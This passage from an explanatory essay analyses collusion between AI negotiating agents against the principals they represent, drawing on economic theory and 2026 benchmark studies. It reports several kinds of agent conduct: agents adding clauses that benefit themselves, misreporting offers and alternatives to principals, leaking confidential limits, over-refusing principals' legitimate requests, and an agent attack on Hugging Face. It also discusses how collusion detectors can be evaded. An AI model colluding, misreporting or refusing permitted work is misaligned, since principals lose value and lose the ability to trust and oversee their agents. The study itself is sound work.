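A principal may also authorise a concession. If the buyer tells its agent to let the supplier have an extra 5 on the price, in thanks for help during a shortage, the agent who does so is following instructions. Authorisation can even cover the clause in deal C, if both principals understand it and want the agents to stay on, since they then intend the agents' extra income. But a principal has not authorised a term merely by failing to forbid it. Deal C may lie well inside both mandates, because a buyer who sets a maximum price and a delivery date will rarely think to forbid terms that keep its agent employed longer than needed.

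| Case | Would another deal have been better for both principals? | Which agents gain from the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Deal C | Yes, A or B | Both |
| Deal D, with a job for the buyer's agent | No | Buyer's agent |
| Deal E, with a job for the buyer's agent | Yes, D | Buyer's agent |
| Deal A, after a poor search | Yes, B | Neither |
| Deal B plus 10 each, paid for by an outsider | No | Neither |
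| Deal B with an authorised concession of 5 | No | Neither |

Only deal C has a "yes" in the middle column and "both" in the last. The principals could, at least in theory, fill in the middle column from the terms and their own preferences. Filling in the last column requires knowledge of the agents' affairs, which is much harder for a principal to get.

### Secrecy, intent and a victim

Hammond and colleagues note that there is no universal definition of collusion. They say that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but they use it for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, for two reasons. First, it can be hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything. Second, the usual definitions are about rivals who would otherwise compete, whereas AI agents may have the same goal from the start and still cooperate in ways nobody wants. Hammond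 and colleagues call such agents "jointly misaligned". The two agents behind deal C fit both descriptions, since their principals hired them as opponents but their own interests coincide.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) also defines collusion by whether the cooperation is undesired. *Colosseum* (Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) treats it as agents jointly pursuing a secondary objective. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a stricter definition. The collaboration must be secret, go against the rules or aims of whoever designed the system, and benefit the colluders at others' expense, but it can be tacit and need not involve explicit malice.

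In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) discuss an influential attempt to define collusion precisely, *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023). Foxabbott and colleagues started with three elements that people usually expect of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at someone else's expense. They kept only the third, reasoning that the harm is the same whether or not the agents act secretly or intentionally.

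Their definition compares two ways for a group to behave. One is weakly collusive relative to the other if it leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off. It is strongly collusive if both are also Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing course alone. Suppose each agent in the equipment case names a deal, and they sign only if they name the same one. If both name A, neither gains by switching, because the result would be no deal, and the same is true if both name C. With the agents as colluders and the principals as victims, deal C is therefore strongly collusive relative to A. It is not collusive relative to no deal, because it leaves the principals better off.

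Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion lets the analyst choose the colluders and the victims, so it covers more than collusion against principals. If the buyer's agent takes a job from the supplier in return for deal D, the agent and the supplier are colluding against the buyer. The definition also covers cases where both principals collude against a competitor by profiting from a promise that hurts it.

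Rose and colleagues object that this implicitly relies on intention. Saying that an agent is better off requires knowing its payoffs, and it's unclear whether language models have consistent ones. They point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. No agent was worse off, and none was clearly better off except by the goals OpenAI had set for it. The important effect was the harm to Hugging Face. They also object to fixed lists of colluders and victims, because agents can change roles during a game.

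One definition of collusion leaves out the agents' payoffs. A group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and each then takes an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the harm, so that removing a message would have prevented it. Testing this means rerunning events without the message, which is not always possible, so in practice the test is whether communication and harm are correlated.

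| Definition | Secrecy needed? | Intent needed? | Victim needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Usual, not needed | No | No, but someone must not want the cooperation |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Yes | No explicit malice | Yes |
| Foxabbott and colleagues | No | No, but the agents need payoffs | Yes |
| Rose and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Collusion against principals | No | No, but a side benefit must explain the choice | Yes, both principals |

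Secrecy would be a poor requirement for collusion between negotiators. The clause in deal C is in the signed contract, where either principal can read it, but the principals don't know that the same contract was available without it. Requiring communication would not help either, since negotiators always communicate.

The disagreement about payoffs matters more. Rose and colleagues want a detector that sounds an alarm when a group of agents does harm, and for that purpose it makes little difference what the agents gained. But the right remedy depends on it. A principal who lost money because its agent searched poorly needs a more skilful agent, while one who lost money to a clause that benefited the agents needs an agent with different incentives. A definition that ignores the agents' gains would call both cases collusion. Including them means that someone has to find out what the agents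 stood to gain.

### When private agreements between agents help

Economists have studied private agreements between agents since the 1980s, mostly in firms and regulated industries. They do not assume that such agreements are harmful, and in some of their models the principal gains from them.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) describes a harmful kind of cooperation. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether conditions make the job easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof, which he can hide but not forge. Without proof that the job is easy, the owner has to pay as if it might be hard, and a worker whose job is easy keeps the difference. If that difference is 10, the worker would pay the supervisor up to 10 to hide the proof, and Tirole assumes they can hold each other to the bargain.

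The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least 10 for handing over proof and lowering his basic salary to make up for it. But then the supervisor's income depends on whether he happens to find proof, and if he dislikes risk, he will want compensation for that. The possibility of collusion therefore costs the owner money even though nobody pays a bribe.

*Regulating Trade among Agents* (1990), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, examines private agreements between agents who work for the same principal. Two salespeople on commission, for example, might agree to pool their earnings. If they can see only the sales figures, which their employer also sees, the agreement hurts her. Each then keeps only half the commission on any extra sales, so both work less hard. She also gains nothing from it, since she could have written pooled pay into their contracts herself.

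The result can reverse if the two can observe each other's effort and enforce promises about it. Each then promises to work hard if the other shares the risk of a bad month. The employer couldn't have written such a contract, because she can't see their effort. Since they each bear less risk, she can pay them less for bearing it or give them stronger incentives.

Whether the employer gains overall depends on how much luck the two people have in common. In a simple symmetric version of the model, each person's sales equal effort plus luck, luck varies equally for both, and ρ is the correlation between their luck, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Without private agreements, the employer can use each person's sales to correct the other's pay for shared luck, such as a recession. For incentives of a given strength, the variance left in each person's pay is then proportional to 1 − ρ². If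 they pool their pay and watch each other, it is proportional to (1 + ρ)/2.

| Correlation of luck (ρ) | Variance with corrected pay, no private agreements | Variance with pooled pay and mutual observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Pooling leaves less risk than comparing the two agents whenever ρ is below one half. Above that, the employer does better by comparing them, and private agreements interfere with the comparison. If she pays people for outselling a colleague, the colleagues can agree to both work less, and neither will fall behind.

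Hideshi Itoh reached a similar conclusion in *Coalitions, Incentives, and Risk Sharing* (1993), with fewer restrictions on how agents are paid. A principal can gain from letting agents form a coalition when they dislike risk, see each other's effort and can enforce agreements about it. In the simplest case, luck affects each agent's results independently, so the principal has no reason to compare the agents and can pay each on his own results. The agents then have no contest to fix, and they can still insure each other.

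*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, studies two firms that supply complementary inputs to the same principal. Each firm knows only its own costs, the two firms' costs are unrelated, and an outsider who knows neither firm's costs arranges their private agreement. A firm that would lie to the principal about its costs would also lie to its partner to get a larger share of their joint gains. This makes collusion difficult enough that a principal who can offer each firm different terms does as well as if the firms could not collude. A principal who has to offer both firms the same terms is worse off when they collude.

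### From one principal to two

In all four models, a single principal sets the pay of everyone who might collude and bears the loss if they do. In a negotiation, each principal controls only its own agent's pay and can't see what the other agent earns. The principals are also opponents, so the buyer might be happy for the supplier's agent to be careless. The models therefore apply only partly to negotiations, and the applications that follow are extrapolations.

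What agents know about each other matters as much with two principals as with one. The supplier's agent can see whether the buyer's agent prepared well and asked good questions, but the buyer can't. This helps both principals if each agent wants a reputation for good work, but it also lets agents who want the clause trust each other with it. Laffont and Martimort's result suggests that suspicion between agents protects principals, and AI agents may be less suspicious of each other than people are. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may often deal with others very like themselves, for instance because both run on the same chatbot. Some decision theorists think such an agent should reason that the other will probably make the same choice. By reasoning this way, two copies of one model might arrive at the clause without either having to propose it first.

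Tirole's remedy is harder to apply. Suppose the buyer offers its agent a reward for reporting any attempt to add a clause that serves the agents. A reward of just over 2 would exceed the agent's own gain from the clause, but the supplier's agent also gains 2 and could offer him most of that to keep quiet, so the reward has to exceed 4. Because the clause needs both agents, a reward that works for one protects both principals, though only the buyer pays for it. The two agents could also stage a proposal, report it and share the reward. Tirole rules this out by assuming that the supervisor can't forge proof, but a buyer can't assume this about its agent's account of what the other agent said.

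Suppose agents on opposite sides of a deal pool their commissions, as Holmström and Milgrom's agents do. Each principal pays its agent 1% of the amount by which the deal beats the principal's best alternative, and the agents secretly agree to share their commissions equally. The price then doesn't affect what either agent earns, because a change in price raises one commission by as much as it lowers the other. Deals B and D both beat no deal by 50 in total and pay the pair 0.5, while deal A pays them only 0.2. The agents therefore have good reason to find the early delivery and long contract that make B better than A, but no reason to care how the principals divide the gain.

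This is not collusion against both principals, since no other deal would be better for both than B or D. But it leaves each principal without anyone defending its share, and one of them can end up worse off than if it had never sent anyone to negotiate, because agents do not usually repay a commission when a deal turns out badly. Suppose the agents take deal B and move the price by 35 in the supplier's favour. The supplier gets 90 and the buyer gets 30, which is 10 less than the buyer would have had without negotiating. The buyer's agent earns nothing and the supplier's agent earns 0.6, so their shared pot is larger than it would have been under deal B at its original price.

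## Conduct that loyal and colluding agents have in common

A principal who doubts a deal will usually look first at what the agents did. They may have shared a lot of information, conceded points that mattered to their principals, met privately, drafted the contract together, or helped each other get it approved. Colluding agents and good negotiators both do all of these things, so the principal needs a further fact to tell them apart. The fact needed depends on the kind of conduct.

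### Telling the other side one's priorities

Disclosure is the hardest of these to judge, because joint gains depend on it and it can also badly hurt a principal. The buyer's agent in the equipment case can't trade a long contract for early delivery until the supplier's agent learns, from his statements or offers, that the buyer cares more about delivery. But if he also reveals the most the buyer would pay, the supplier can take nearly all of the gain.

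The other side can use a principal's priorities to see which terms to change, and her reservation value to see how far it can push. An ovenmaker who hears that the bakery's owner wants delivery before the end of June can look for a way to deliver by then. One who hears that she would pay up to $105,000 can ask for $104,900 and expect her to accept.

The other side can exploit priorities too. A supplier that knows how badly the buyer wants early delivery can charge more for it, which is one way to reach deal D, where the buyer gets only 2 more than its best alternative. But unless the supplier also knows the buyer's limit, it has to guess how much more to charge, and it could lose the whole deal by guessing too high.

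In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both kinds of information on ten AI models. Two copies of the same model traded two kinds of goods. Each knew what the goods were worth to itself and how many the other held. In one condition each agent also learned how the other ranked the goods, and in another it learned exactly what they were worth to the other. The exact values also reveal the reservation value. An agent that makes no deal keeps what it has, so anyone who knows its values can work out the worst exchange it would accept. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that four of the models achieved.

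| Model | Knowing the other side's ranking | Knowing its exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol needed little more than the ranking, and it used the exact values to bargain harder. In the markets where the agent that moved second could gain most at the other's expense, counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but shrank the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent ended up 11.1 percentage points better off and the first 22.5 points worse off. The exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, which had been missing a good part of the gain.

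With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, because there were far more possible exchanges. So "share priorities and hide limits" is sound advice for a capable agent in a simple deal, but less so in a complicated one. Conversation can make up for some of the missing information. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 percentage points when the agents began with no information about each other's values, but by only 2.8 when they knew them exactly.

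Erdogan and colleagues also had the agents haggle over the price of a single item. They told the agents either both sides' exact limits or only whether a profitable deal existed. When GPT-5.1 played both sides and had time for one offer and one reply, a seller who made the offer got 68.8% of the gain when the agents didn't know the limits and 97.3% when they did. When the buyer made the offer, knowing the limits cut the seller's share from 27.4% to 0.4%. But with four messages, knowing the limits also raised the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal from 70% to 93.3%. A loyal agent's best reason for revealing a limit is that, if the bargaining range is narrow, two agents who bluff about their limits may wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

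### The price of one sentence

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how much an agent can lose by disclosing its principal's limit. The paper introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 test negotiations in which an AI agent acts for someone who wants, for example, a refund or a buyer for a bicycle. A script plays the other side, starting from an extreme offer and conceding step by step towards a hidden limit. That limit becomes more generous if the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or, where possible, escalates the complaint. If the agent names its principal's reservation value, the script offers exactly that value and doesn't move again.

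Liu wrote a rule-based agent that shares evidence, asks its principal for permission when it should, and never reveals its principal's limit. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could reach, it averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and kept the rest of the strategy the same, every agreement was exactly at the limit, so the average fell to 0.

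The zero follows from how Liu wrote the script, so it describes the worst case. Liu calls the script harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. The 97.3% that GPT-5.1 took as a seller suggests that some models do exploit a limit, at least when it is in their instructions and they make the only offer.

Liu also tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. One was bargaining with an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit. It asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got $145.

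In 48% of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, the agent had accepted terms worse than the principal's limit, exceeded its authority, or given away something confidential. Each of these breaches a duty that Liu took from the law on human agents. The rate ran from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they accepted a deal beyond it, so a principal who checked only that the terms were within its limit would have missed most of the leaks.

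These breaches aren't collusion, since the script had nothing to offer the models in return, but they show that a leak alone proves little. Suppose 5 of every 100 agents are colluding and always reveal the limit. If the other 95 are as careless as Qwen3.5-9B, which revealed it in 40% of negotiations, 38 of them will reveal it too, and only 5 of the 43 leaks (12%) will come from colluders. If the 95 are as careful as Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which revealed it in 2%, only about 2 of them will, and roughly 70% of the leaks will come from colluders. A leak is therefore much stronger evidence of collusion when it comes from a model that rarely leaks when loyal.

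### Facts the task needs and facts that can hurt the principal

An agent buying an oven for its principal has to tell the seller something, so it cannot prevent leaks by staying silent. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides what the principal tells the agent into necessary information, which the agent can safely disclose to get the task done, and exploitable information, which would give the other side an advantage. In a purchase, the specifications and the required date are necessary. The most the buyer would pay, a desperate deadline and the lack of any alternative are exploitable.

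To measure leaks, Huang and colleagues give each reply to a second model that plays the opponent and knows nothing about the principal except what the conversation reveals. It lists the private facts it can work out, and a judge compares them and the reply itself with the exploitable list. The score is

*L* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *wₘsₘ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₘ*)

where *sᵢ* is how fully the opponent could recover fact *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how damaging the fact is. A strong hint can therefore count as heavily as a plain statement. In training, the model earns *U* − 0.5*L*, where *U* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reply served the principal. An agent that says nothing useful and leaks nothing earns 0, so it has no reason to settle for silence.

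Training on this reward cut the leakage of Llama-3.1-8B from 37% to 6% and raised its usefulness from 58% to 63%. The model had evidently been giving away facts for no benefit. Even after training, an agent typically leaked by making a legitimate request and attaching a supporting fact nobody had asked for.

Huang and colleagues built these scenarios so that no task ever requires an exploitable fact, which leaves out the hard part of the problem. In an actual negotiation, the same fact can be both required and exploitable. A month's delay would cost the bakery's owner $5,000 in sales, and an ovenmaker who knew this could raise its price. But the maker would also want to know it before spending $3,000 on overtime to deliver on time. The owner's agent can avoid revealing the figure by asking what on-time delivery would cost and agreeing to any price below $5,000. Disclosure is harder to avoid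 in the equipment case, where the buyer's preference for early delivery makes deal B possible but also gives the supplier a reason to hold out for deal D. Nobody could classify that preference in advance as only required or only exploitable.

### Guarding too much

PrincipalBench, from Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), has 75 scenarios in which a principal briefs an agent, which then talks to someone who probes and pressures it. The agent can fail by revealing a secret, giving in, hinting that its principal is desperate, putting a secret into a document, or mishandling what it knows about a third party. It can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing its own principal's reasonable requests, such as one for a summary of her notes.

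Nine of the 13 models Li and Shi tested failed in fewer than 20% of cases, one failed in 46%, and three failed in 54% to 75%. The three worst models leaked in 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine best. The three failed almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations, compared with 14% for the nine. Li and Shi tried instructions, several kinds of training and more data, but each method that reduced leaks or refusals either made the other worse or fell short on both. They concluded that the trade-off is structural.

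Later results only partly support this. On PrincipalBench, Huang and colleagues' trained version of Qwen3-4B leaked in 10.2% of cases and wrongly refused in 11.1%. The best-known comparison, Li and Shi's trained Qwen model, is twice the size but leaked in 12.0% and wrongly refused in 29.6%, so some of the trade-off came from the training method. But when Liu gave Li and Shi's loyalty instructions to Qwen3.5-9B, it committed fewer breaches but reached a deal in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%.

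SovereignNegotiation-Bench, *Loyal Agents* and PrincipalBench each score a single agent acting for a single principal, and none of them counts what the other principal gets. SovereignNegotiation-Bench does reward an agent for producing a receipt, and *Loyal Agents* rewards it for passing on necessary facts, but tests like these mostly reward guarding information. Two agents that always guarded information would never mention their priorities in the equipment case. Unless their offers revealed those priorities, as offers do in Faratin and colleagues' procedure, the agents would probably stop at deal A. Each principal would then lose far more than they do from the clause in deal C, even though both agents would have a perfect record on confidentiality.

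A more useful test is what the principal gained from the disclosure. If the buyer's agent says that delivery matters most and the buyer gets early delivery on good terms, the disclosure helped the buyer. But if colluding agents tell each other both limits, they learn that deal B leaves each principal 25 above its best alternative. They then know that a clause benefiting the agents could take almost 25 from each principal before either would do better by walking away. Revealing a limit rarely helps a principal, so an agent who did it on purpose should be able to show that the principal agreed beforehand.

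### Conceding an issue

An agent who accepts a long contract in return for early delivery has made a good trade for the buyer. But a manager who reads only the clause on contract length sees only the loss and may think the agent was weak or disloyal, so a concession can be judged only together with what the agent got in return.

An agent sometimes makes a concession and gets nothing in return. That may mean someone has bribed it, but AI agents may also do this for a more ordinary reason. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, report that leading models routinely abandon a disputed position after limited resistance, which they attribute to training that makes assistants agreeable and eager for consensus. Before they trained a small model to negotiate, it opened below its target price only 3% of the time when it played the buyer, so it usually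 had no room to raise its offer without exceeding the target. After training, it opened below its target 78% of the time.

Li and Shi illustrate the weakness with a used-car sale. The owner asks $15,000, tells her agent that she wants at least $12,000, and forbids it to reveal this. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him $12,000. He then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it, and the agent says that this works and that the owner is "pretty motivated". An owner who read this exchange could easily suspect a bribe, even though the agent gained nothing.

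The benefit from a concession can also go to someone other than the client. A lawyer who settles fifty cases a year with the same insurer can give way in one client's case and get a concession in another's. The lawyer's clients as a group may gain from this, but the client who bore the loss did not agree to it. If the same client has both cases, the exchange is an ordinary trade on priorities, spread over two settlements. So the lawyer needs to show the client both that the insurer gave something back and who received it.

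### Talking in private

Negotiators often leave the room to talk alone because an idea raised in front of principals sounds like an offer. If the buyer's agent asks across the table what the supplier would offer in return for a ten-year contract, his own purchasing director may object before anyone hears the answer. In private, he can ask, learn that the supplier would deliver three months sooner, and bring his director a proposal. A private conversation is also the natural place to suggest the clause in deal C, since an agent who suggested it in front of either principal would have to explain whom it was for.

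AI agents talk almost entirely out of their principals' hearing. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, a week-long experiment that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bargained for about seventy people. After giving instructions, the people stepped aside, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. People delegate to avoid following the conversation themselves, so agents talking privately can't count as evidence of collusion.

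Whether a private conversation suggests collusion depends on whom the agents keep it from. Loyal agents may want to keep it from the press, from rivals, or from the other side's principal, but they seldom have a reason to keep it from their own. One exception is something the other agent says in confidence. For example, the supplier's agent may say off the record that the supplier's factory will be idle in March. The buyer's agent may have promised not to repeat this, but he can still ask for delivery in March. Agents make and keep such promises because they learn more that way. A principal should worry much more if the agents hide matters that concern themselves, such as a job offer or a discussion of their fees, because hiding these cannot help the principal get a better deal.

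### Drafting terms together

Working on a single draft lets agents change several terms at once, which is how they get from deal A to deal B. It also makes it harder to tell who asked for what. When the sides exchange rival proposals, it is clear which side made each demand. With a joint draft, the buyer's agent can tell the buyer that the supplier insisted on the clause that prolongs the agents' engagements, while the supplier's agent tells the supplier that the buyer insisted. Each principal then believes the other won't sign without the clause and has no reason to question it.

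Loyal agents also write clauses that neither principal requested. A procedure for settling disputes or a schedule of inspections, for example, may serve both sides. But a loyal agent can name a principal who benefits, and that principal will confirm the benefit when asked. No such principal exists for the clause in deal C. A phone call between the buyer and the supplier would reveal that neither had wanted it, but few principals make that call, partly because they hired agents to avoid having to talk to each other.

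A joint draft can also reveal a secret. One of Li and Shi's categories of failure covers agents that keep a secret in conversation and then write it down. In their example, the owner of the car asks her agent to draft a listing, and the agent includes that she is willing to take $12,000. A contract can also reveal a secret, for example by stating a maximum budget in a recital (the introductory part that explains the background). The owner could have caught the leak by reading the listing before it went out, but she has no chance to correct a spoken remark.

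### Helping the other agent persuade its own principal

A deal that serves both principals can still fail because one of them misunderstands it. The political scientist Robert Putnam examined the diplomatic version of this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one table, and with legislators, parties and interest groups at home at another. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a side's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

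Each leader has an interest in the other's popularity, because a leader with more support at home can get more agreements approved. But a small win-set (the range of agreements that would be approved at home) can be an advantage, because a negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament would never accept that" may get better terms. An agent who works to make his own principal more flexible may therefore be giving away bargaining power.

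A win-set, unlike a bargaining range, depends on what the principal believes. The supplier might reject early delivery because she thinks it would need a night shift costing $20,000. Suppose the buyer's agent writes that the buyer will take the machines in two shipments, which makes the night shift unnecessary, and the supplier's agent shows her the letter. Her win-set grows because she has learned something true. The two agents could also get her to accept deal C without making a false statement, by showing her that it is worth 38 to her, compared with 30 for no deal, and leaving out that deal A, the same contract without the clause, would have been worth 40. How much a principal must know for her consent to count depends on what she would prefer if she were fully informed.

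Walton and McKersie's account of bargaining within one's own side also applies here. A union negotiator may be convinced that the firm can afford only a 4% pay rise when his members expect 10%. The firm's negotiator could help him by opening the accounts to the members, or by refusing everything for three nights and then pretending to give in at 4%, so that the members believe he fought for it. Both kinds of help may produce the same contract. But if the firm could have paid 6%, the members could discover this from the accounts, whereas the staged refusal would hide it from them.

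An agent sometimes misleads its principal without colluding with the other side. In 27% of its negotiations in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, gpt-oss-20b asked its principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. The other models did so in at most 7% of theirs. Liu does not count this as a breach, because some of these requests sought permission for a counteroffer. But a principal who mistakes the amount for a real offer doesn't know what she is agreeing to.

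One way to tell informing a principal from manufacturing her consent is to ask whether the help would still work if she knew about it. This test is not Putnam's or Walton and McKersie's. Opening the accounts persuades the union's members just as well if they know the two negotiators arranged it, but the three nights of refusal lose their effect once the members find out that these were arranged too.

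Putnam's main case, the 1978 Bonn economic summit, is mixed. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted the stimulus, but according to Putnam he privately favoured it and let the other leaders push him into it, because he would have struggled to get it through at home as his own policy. The American promise was real, and Germans could weigh it knowing all the terms. But Schmidt's reluctance was partly an act, and it would not have persuaded anyone who knew he wanted the policy.

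## Comparing the deal with each principal's real alternatives

Because loyal and colluding agents behave so similarly, a principal may learn more from the deal than from the talks. The simplest check is whether each principal prefers the deal to the best alternative they really had. If one doesn't, that principal's agent should have rejected it.

*PieArena* (2026), which tests AI models in realistic negotiations, gives this rule in mathematical form. Let *uᵢ*(*x*) be the value of outcome *x* to party *i*, and *bᵢ* the value of that party's best alternative. The party should refuse any deal with *uᵢ*(*x*) < *bᵢ*. It may also reasonably refuse a deal worth exactly *bᵢ*, because signing takes effort and carries some risk.

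In the equipment case, *b* is 40 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier. The table shows how far each deal is above or below those figures. The last column shows the same comparison for a buyer who believed its alternative was worth only 25.

| Deal | Buyer's gain over no deal | Supplier's gain over no deal | Buyer's apparent gain, if it thinks its alternative is worth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 25 |
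| B | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| D | 2 | 48 | 17 |
| E | −8 | 40 | 7 |

Only deal E fails the test. The buyer can discover this without knowing anything about the supplier's side, so the test is far easier to use than one that requires both principals' figures.

### When the agent supplies the figure

The buyer may have only its agent's figure for the value of its alternative. Suppose the agent collected quotes from rival suppliers and says the best is worth 25, when it is worth 40. Deal E then seems to beat walking away by 7, and the buyer approves it. To apply the test properly, the buyer needs the true value of the alternative, for example by getting the quote directly from the rival.

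An agent can have a reason to understate his principal's alternative even if nobody has bribed him. If the buyer's agent earns a commission of 1% of the amount by which a deal beats the buyer's best alternative, deal B earns him $250. If the buyer thinks its alternative is worth only 25, the same deal earns him $400.

AI agents quite often give their principals wrong accounts of a negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, an AI model played the principal. It could talk privately with its agent and had to approve the final deal, but it couldn't see the two agents' messages to each other. In about 13% of these negotiations, the agent contradicted the talks or left out an important alternative when reporting to its principal. The rate ranged from 1.3%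 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its principal to accept an offer, claiming the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

In these games, both sides got zero if they failed to agree, so the results don't measure how often agents misreport an outside offer, such as a rival's quote. But an agent that misreports the other side's offers may well misreport a rival's too. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, GPT-o4-mini most of all, invented claims about their best alternative when bargaining. Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between misreporting and the principal's payout (*r* = 0.03), so a good payout doesn't show that the agent's account was accurate.

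Overestimating the alternative also costs money. A buyer that thinks its alternative is worth 55 will reject deal A, even though A is worth 10 more than its real alternative.

### Alternatives that the agent neglected or lost

An honest agent can still report too low a value for his principal's alternatives if he barely looked for any. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants chose among businesses that sent them proposals. Every model favoured the proposal that arrived first, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time.

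*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent facing three buyers, whose opening offers of $9.00 to $10.50 gave little hint of what they could pay. Before training, the agent bargained only with the buyer who had offered $10.50 and had a budget of $25.40, and never contacted the one with a budget of $40.11. After training, it asked all three for the list price of $34.99 before choosing one to pursue. If the untrained agent had sold for $24, the seller would have seen a price far above every other offer, without learning that another buyer could have paid the full list price.

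An agent can also lose an alternative that its principal already had. Suppose the rival's quote, worth 40 to the buyer, expires on 1 June because the buyer's agent didn't extend it, and the next best quote is worth 25. If E is now the only deal on offer in the negotiation, the buyer should sign it, because E is worth 32 to the buyer. But the buyer is still 8 worse off than it would have been with the expired quote, and its agent is at fault for that loss.

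The buyer can therefore decide whether to sign by comparing the deal with what its alternative is worth that day. It may need a different figure to judge its agent, namely the value of the best alternative that reasonable care would have found and kept open. If the rival had gone bankrupt, both figures would be 25, and the agent would have done nothing wrong.

Agents who earn a fee only when they close a deal have little reason to consider their principals' alternatives. If the fee is 1 for any deal and 0 otherwise, the buyer's agent earns more by signing E than by walking away. AI agents often show a similar bias towards closing. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents running on GPT-5.4 and three other models completed nearly all their tasks, but often got much less value for their principals than they could have. The benchmark scores the agent's process separately from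 the result, which distinguishes an agent that searched carefully from one that got lucky.

In 10% of Liu's test negotiations, no deal within the principal's limit was possible, so the faithful choice was to walk away. Across all the scenarios, the 17 models accepted terms below the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, as someone might after getting a better offer elsewhere. Of the deals that agents signed after such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit.

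### When the alternative is a gamble

The buyer's 40 may be an average over several possible outcomes. Suppose the rival supplier has a waiting list. If its machines arrive in time, they are worth 60 to the buyer. If they don't, the buyer has to keep its old machines, which are worth 10. With a 60% chance of timely delivery, the alternative is worth

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40

Deal E is worth 32, so it would pass the test if the chance of timely delivery were below 44% (0.44 × 60 + 0.56 × 10 = 32). An agent who wants the buyer to accept E could describe the rival's offer accurately but put the chance at 40%. The buyer would find it hard to prove afterwards that the agent's estimate was dishonest.

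A buyer who dislikes risk might reasonably value this gamble at only 30 and prefer deal E. That is the buyer's choice, so a loyal agent would describe both outcomes and their odds instead of giving a single figure adjusted for the agent's own caution. The deal can be risky too. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier fails to deliver under deal D, leaving the buyer with its old machines, D is worth 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 10 = 38.8 on average, slightly less than the alternative.

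The buyer should compare the offers using the odds as they looked when it signed. At that point, deal A was worth 10 more than the gamble on the rival. That remains true even if the rival turns out to deliver on time, which would make its offer worth 60 and A look like a mistake.

### When the agents change what happens without a deal

Agents can make a bad deal pass by making the principal's alternative worse. Suppose the supplier also maintains the buyer's existing machines, and the two agents arrange for the supplier to threaten to stop maintaining them if the talks fail. The buyer's best alternative falls from 40 to 30. Deal E now passes, even though the figure for the alternative is accurate.

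The supplier might have made the same threat without any help, to get a better price. In that case, 30 is what the buyer can expect without a deal, and its agent should negotiate on that basis while looking for another maintenance firm. So when a principal judges its own agent, it should ignore any fall in the alternative that the agent helped to cause, but count any fall that the other side caused alone.

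Deadlines raise the same question. Before spending money on a custom design, a supplier may reasonably ask the buyer not to talk to rivals for 60 days. But if the buyer's best alternative is a rival's quote that expires on day 50, the buyer's agent gives it up by agreeing.

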